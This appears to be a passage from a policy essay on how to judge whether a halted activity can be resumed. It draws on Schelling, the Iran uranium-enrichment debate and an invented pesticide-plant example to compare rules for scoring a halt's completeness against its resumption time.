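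Large promises can also be divided into small ones. If two people each agree to give a million dollars to charity on condition that the other does, whoever gives first risks being cheated. Schelling suggests they take turns giving small amounts, so neither risks more than one installment. A halted organization could give up its assets in the same way, a few at a time, as the principal or the other party does its share. North Korea did this in 2008, when it matched the speed of disablement to deliveries of fuel oil. The drawback was that each late delivery gave it a reason to stop.

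Half a century later, Schelling doubted that destroying capacity could settle the matter between nuclear powers. In *A world without nuclear weapons?*, Schelling (2009) recalled asking in 1976 whether India, which had exploded a nuclear device two years earlier, "had" the bomb. He compared this with asking whether Switzerland has an army, and answered that it doesn't really, but could have one tomorrow if it decided today. A useful answer about India would be a schedule of how many weapons it could produce and how soon. The United States took about five years to build its first two, and Schelling thought India might now need a few weeks or less.

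On this view, no country that has built the bomb can be entirely without it, because the ability to build another cannot be abolished. Schelling expected that if a dozen countries disarmed but could rearm quickly, each would plan to rebuild first and to attack the others' laboratories before they could do the same. "It would be a nervous world," he wrote, and he preferred one with a limited number of weapons that nobody was in a hurry to use.

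Other writers have hoped that the ability to rebuild would keep the peace. Ford (2010) traces the modern form of this idea to Jonathan Schell's 1984 book *The Abolition*. Under what Ford calls countervailing reconstitution, a country tempted to break a ban on nuclear weapons would hold back, knowing the others could rearm too. Gan's model of an AI pause relies on a similar threat. Schelling's objection to the nuclear version is about speed. Everyone's ability to restart is a reason to hurry if the first country to rebuild gains a decisive advantage, but a reason not to bother if it gains little before the others catch up. So Schelling's work supports destroying an asset when one organization is making a promise to others, but gives much less support when several rivals have all promised to stop and each relies on the others' fear of a race.

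### Zero enrichment or inspected enrichment

This question has been central to American policy on Iran for more than twenty years. One camp wants Iran to stop enriching uranium altogether and dismantle its plants, while the other would let it enrich a little under close inspection.

Andrea Stricker argues for dismantlement in *6 Essential Requirements for a Good Iran Nuclear Deal*, published in May 2026 by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute. Under her proposal, Iran would give up all its enriched uranium, more than 9,000 kilograms, and accept a permanent ban on enrichment. It would also dismantle, export or destroy its enrichment plants, its centrifuges and the workshops that make them. Stricker particularly objects to leaving sites "idle yet fully intact", a standard that would have ruled out the 2015 deal's arrangement at Fordow. As a fallback, she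 proposes a firm 20-year ban combined with verified destruction, so that Iran's institutional knowledge would fade during the ban.

Stricker estimates that the strikes of 2025 and 2026 lengthened the time Iran would need for a crude bomb from about six months to as much as two and a half years, provided it gets no foreign help. US intelligence gave a much shorter estimate the same month, nine months to a year for a finished weapon. Stricker still wants everything dismantled, partly because governments change. In February, FDD (2026) had warned that Iran could "wait out the clock" until a later president was less willing to use force. The Middle East Forum's *Iran Must Be Stripped of All Nuclear Capabilities* argues that a country can reverse a freeze within months, as Iran did after the United States left the 2015 deal, while rebuilding dismantled plants would take years.

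Opponents start from the fact that Iran cannot unlearn what it knows. The Arms Control Association's *Zero Enrichment* (2025), written just before the first strikes, argues that the United States therefore has to decide how much risk it can tolerate. The association proposed holding enrichment below 5 percent, capping the uranium stock and total centrifuge capacity, and giving inspectors daily access. It argued that lengthening breakout time from a few days to three to four months would give governments a chance to deal with Iran before turning to force. It noted that Japan, Brazil, Germany and the Netherlands all have enrichment plants on their soil and no nuclear weapons of their own.

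Iran's reasons for keeping the plants make it hard to tell hedging from ordinary caution. In the 1970s Iran invested $1 billion in a European enrichment company, which entitled it to a tenth of the fuel, but it never received any. More recently, the United States left the 2015 deal and quickly restored its sanctions. If that happened again after Iran had scrapped its centrifuges, Iran would need much longer to regain its bargaining power than the United States would. Each government would like to be able to reverse its own concessions while making the other's permanent. Sanctions relief is also a halt that leaves capacity intact, and the Arms Control Association's *Pragmatic Nuclear Priorities for Renewed U.S.-Iran Talks* recommends limited relief partly because the United States could quickly reverse it.

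An analysis from Brookings falls between the camps, accepting very limited, verifiable enrichment but objecting to any limits that expire on a fixed date. The Stimson Center also concludes from the 2015 deal that verifiable limits are enough to build confidence. If the limits were permanent, Iran could not wait for them to expire, but it could still break them.

Stricker argues that only a permanent ban on enrichment is reliable, because enriching uranium to 5 percent takes about 70 percent of the work needed to reach weapons grade. That is true of each kilogram, but breakout time also depends on the size of the stockpile, so the 2015 deal could allow some enrichment and still keep breakout time at about a year. The 70 percent figure therefore supports a cap on the stockpile more strongly than a ban on enrichment.

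The proposal for inspected enrichment depends on inspectors, who have not seen the most important sites since June 2025. The Arms Control Association writes in *The Trump Administration Must Prioritize Verification in Iran Talks* that any nuclear limits will do little good without effective verification. A breakout time of three or four months calculated from a declared stock means little if Iran has another stock elsewhere. The case for limited enrichment was therefore stronger when the association made it, in June 2025, than at the end of 2026. But dismantlement has the same problem, because nobody can dismantle a plant they have not found. JINSA's *Iran Baseline Report* (2026), which favors a tougher approach, criticizes both American diplomacy and bombing for concentrating too narrowly on known enrichment sites.

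Holding out for zero enrichment has also had a downside. In 2005 Iran offered to limit itself to 164 centrifuges, a single cascade. The association believes the United States refused partly because it demanded zero enrichment. Twenty years later Iran had 125 cascades, about two-thirds of them with more advanced machines. Iran might have broken a 164-machine limit too, but such a limit would have been easy to check. Stricker concedes that Iran would probably reject many of her terms, but says continued pressure would then be better than a deal.

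In early 2026 the White House wanted Iran to give up enrichment, dismantle its plants and have its uranium gas removed. Davenport thought these demands went too far, but that Iran's counteroffer was too lax to be an effective barrier to a weapon. The two sides were no closer by November. Iran's security chief repeated that its enriched uranium would not leave the country, according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*. Nine days later, Reuters' *Araqchi says Iran wants diplomacy to end war; Trump says terms unacceptable* (2026) reported that the foreign minister had called this a red line but said he still believed in "a fair solution".

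The two camps disagree about how reversible Iran's halt to uranium enrichment should be. Neither bases its case on a claim that Iran is enriching uranium now, so they would learn nothing by arguing over whether the halt is complete.

### Three rules and one pesticide plant

A principal could plausibly treat preserved capacity in three ways. It could count every preserved asset against the halt, which is close to what Stricker wants, although she would exempt reactors that are of little use for weapons. It could set a minimum resumption time and object only to assets that push the organization below it, as the Arms Control Association does with its three to four months. Or it could report completeness and reversibility as separate figures.

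An invented case shows how the results differ. A company makes a pesticide in a largely automated plant. Its board orders production to stop because the pesticide has been killing fish, and the plant stops the same day. The company keeps its 40 operators, its control software, its contracts for raw materials and a stockpile of half-finished pesticide. The end point is the first 100 tonnes of finished product, about a month's sales, and the stockpile is just large enough to make that much.

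| Asset | If the company kept it | If the company got rid of it |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 2 days to recall | 60 days to hire and train |
| Code | 1 day to test | 20 days to buy and adapt a standard program |
| Contracts | 5 days to the first delivery | 30 days to sign new ones and get a delivery |
| Stockpile | Ready to use | 45 days to make from raw materials |

The last stage of production takes 8 days. The company can recall the staff and test the code at the same time, and it needs no raw materials while it has the stockpile:

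*Resumption time with everything kept = 2 + 8 = 10 days*

Without the stockpile, the plant would have to wait for a delivery and make the half-finished material first:

*Resumption time without the stockpile = 5 + 45 + 8 = 58 days*

If the board counts every asset, it might give a fifth of the score for stopping production and a fifth for each of the four assets the company gets rid of. If it uses a minimum resumption time instead, and an inspector visits every 30 days and the board would need another 15 to get a court order against a manager who restarted, the minimum should be at least 45 days.

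| What the company gets rid of | Counting every asset | 45-day minimum | Separate figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20% | Fails | 100% complete, 10 days to resume |
| Contracts | 40% | Fails | 100% complete, 10 days to resume |
| Code | 40% | Fails | 100% complete, 28 days to resume |
| Contracts and code | 60% | Fails | 100% complete, 28 days to resume |
| Stockpile | 40% | Passes | 100% complete, 58 days to resume |
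| Staff | 40% | Passes | 100% complete, 68 days to resume |

Counting every asset creates the worst incentives. A company that canceled its contracts and deleted its code would score 60 percent and could resume in 28 days, while one that destroyed only the stockpile would score 40 percent and need 58 days. Managers could therefore choose what to give up so that they earned a good score and could still restart quickly. Different weights would help, but the board would have to calculate the resumption times anyway to choose sensible ones. The opening score is also misleading, because a director who read that the halt was 20 percent complete would think most of the plant was still running, when it has made no pesticide since the order.

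The 45-day minimum is a much better guide to action. It shows that the stockpile and the staff are the assets that matter, and that the company has to give up only one of them, so it can destroy the stockpile and keep 40 people in work. A threshold also suits a government that has to decide whether to act, provided there is a good reason for the number. For example, Finke recommends that a country leaving an AI agreement give four months' notice. The fastest construction of a leading data center has taken about that long, so the remaining members would have time to keep ahead of a newcomer that was building one.

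However, a minimum resumption time is a poor definition of completeness. If the board sends its inspector every week instead of every month, it needs only 22 days' warning. A company that has deleted its code and would need 28 days to resume then goes from failing to passing without having done anything. More frequent inspections make the halt safer without making the company any more compliant. A sharp limit also gives too much importance to small errors in the estimate, since 44 days fails and 46 passes.

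Separate figures avoid these problems. The board can see that the company has obeyed and that it could resume production in 10 days, then decide whether that is acceptable. But this leaves the decision to the board, which may see "100 percent complete" and stop reading. It is therefore best to report the two figures separately and compare the resumption time with the response window. If that time is too short, the board should issue a further order naming the assets the company must give up. From then on, keeping them would count against completeness.

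### Which assets to remove

The worked case also gives a way to weigh each asset:

*Weight of an asset = resumption time without it − resumption time with it*

Removing the staff alone would add 58 days to the resumption time. Removing only the stockpile would add 48, only the code 18, and only the contracts none. As in the claims department, these effects do not simply add up. Once the stockpile is gone, canceling the contracts adds 25 days, raising the resumption time from 58 days to 83. If the staff are gone too, the company needs 113 days with or without the contracts. After each removal, the board therefore has to recalculate how many days removing each remaining item would add.

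The choice of what to remove should take into account what would be lost, as well as how many days a restart would be delayed. Dismissing the staff would cause the longest delay, but they are also the people who can drain the tanks safely and tell investigators how the pesticide reached the river. Destroying the stockpile of half-finished pesticide, after taking samples as evidence, would cause nearly as long a delay and lose much less, because the stockpile has no other use. Deleting the code would delay a restart by 18 days at best, and perhaps not at all, since a programmer may have a copy at home.

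It also matters who controls the restart. If the board trusts the plant's manager to wait for its permission, a resumption time of 10 days is mostly a convenience. If it doesn't, it could move the stockpile to a warehouse run by somebody else. A manager who restarted without permission would then need 58 days, while the board could have the plant running in little more than 10 if the pesticide turned out to be harmless. This gives most of the protection of destroying the stockpile, but still lets the board reverse a mistaken halt. The Arms Control Association suggested something similar for Iran's 60 percent uranium, with a third country such as China, Brazil or a Gulf state helping to guard it. This would put outsiders at the site and might discourage an attack, but the uranium would still be in Iran. North Korea's sealed fuel rods show that a seal gives little protection once the owner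 has expelled the inspectors, so an outside warehouse is much safer than a locked room at the plant.

Undeclared assets deserve the most suspicion. Suppose the company has a second stockpile, also enough for 100 tonnes, in a rented shed. Destroying the declared one would then gain no time, and the board would believe it had 58 days when it had 10. The board should treat concealment as a separate breach, so the order has to require a full inventory and promise not to penalize the company for what it lists. Counting every declared asset against the company would give managers a reason to keep quiet about the shed.
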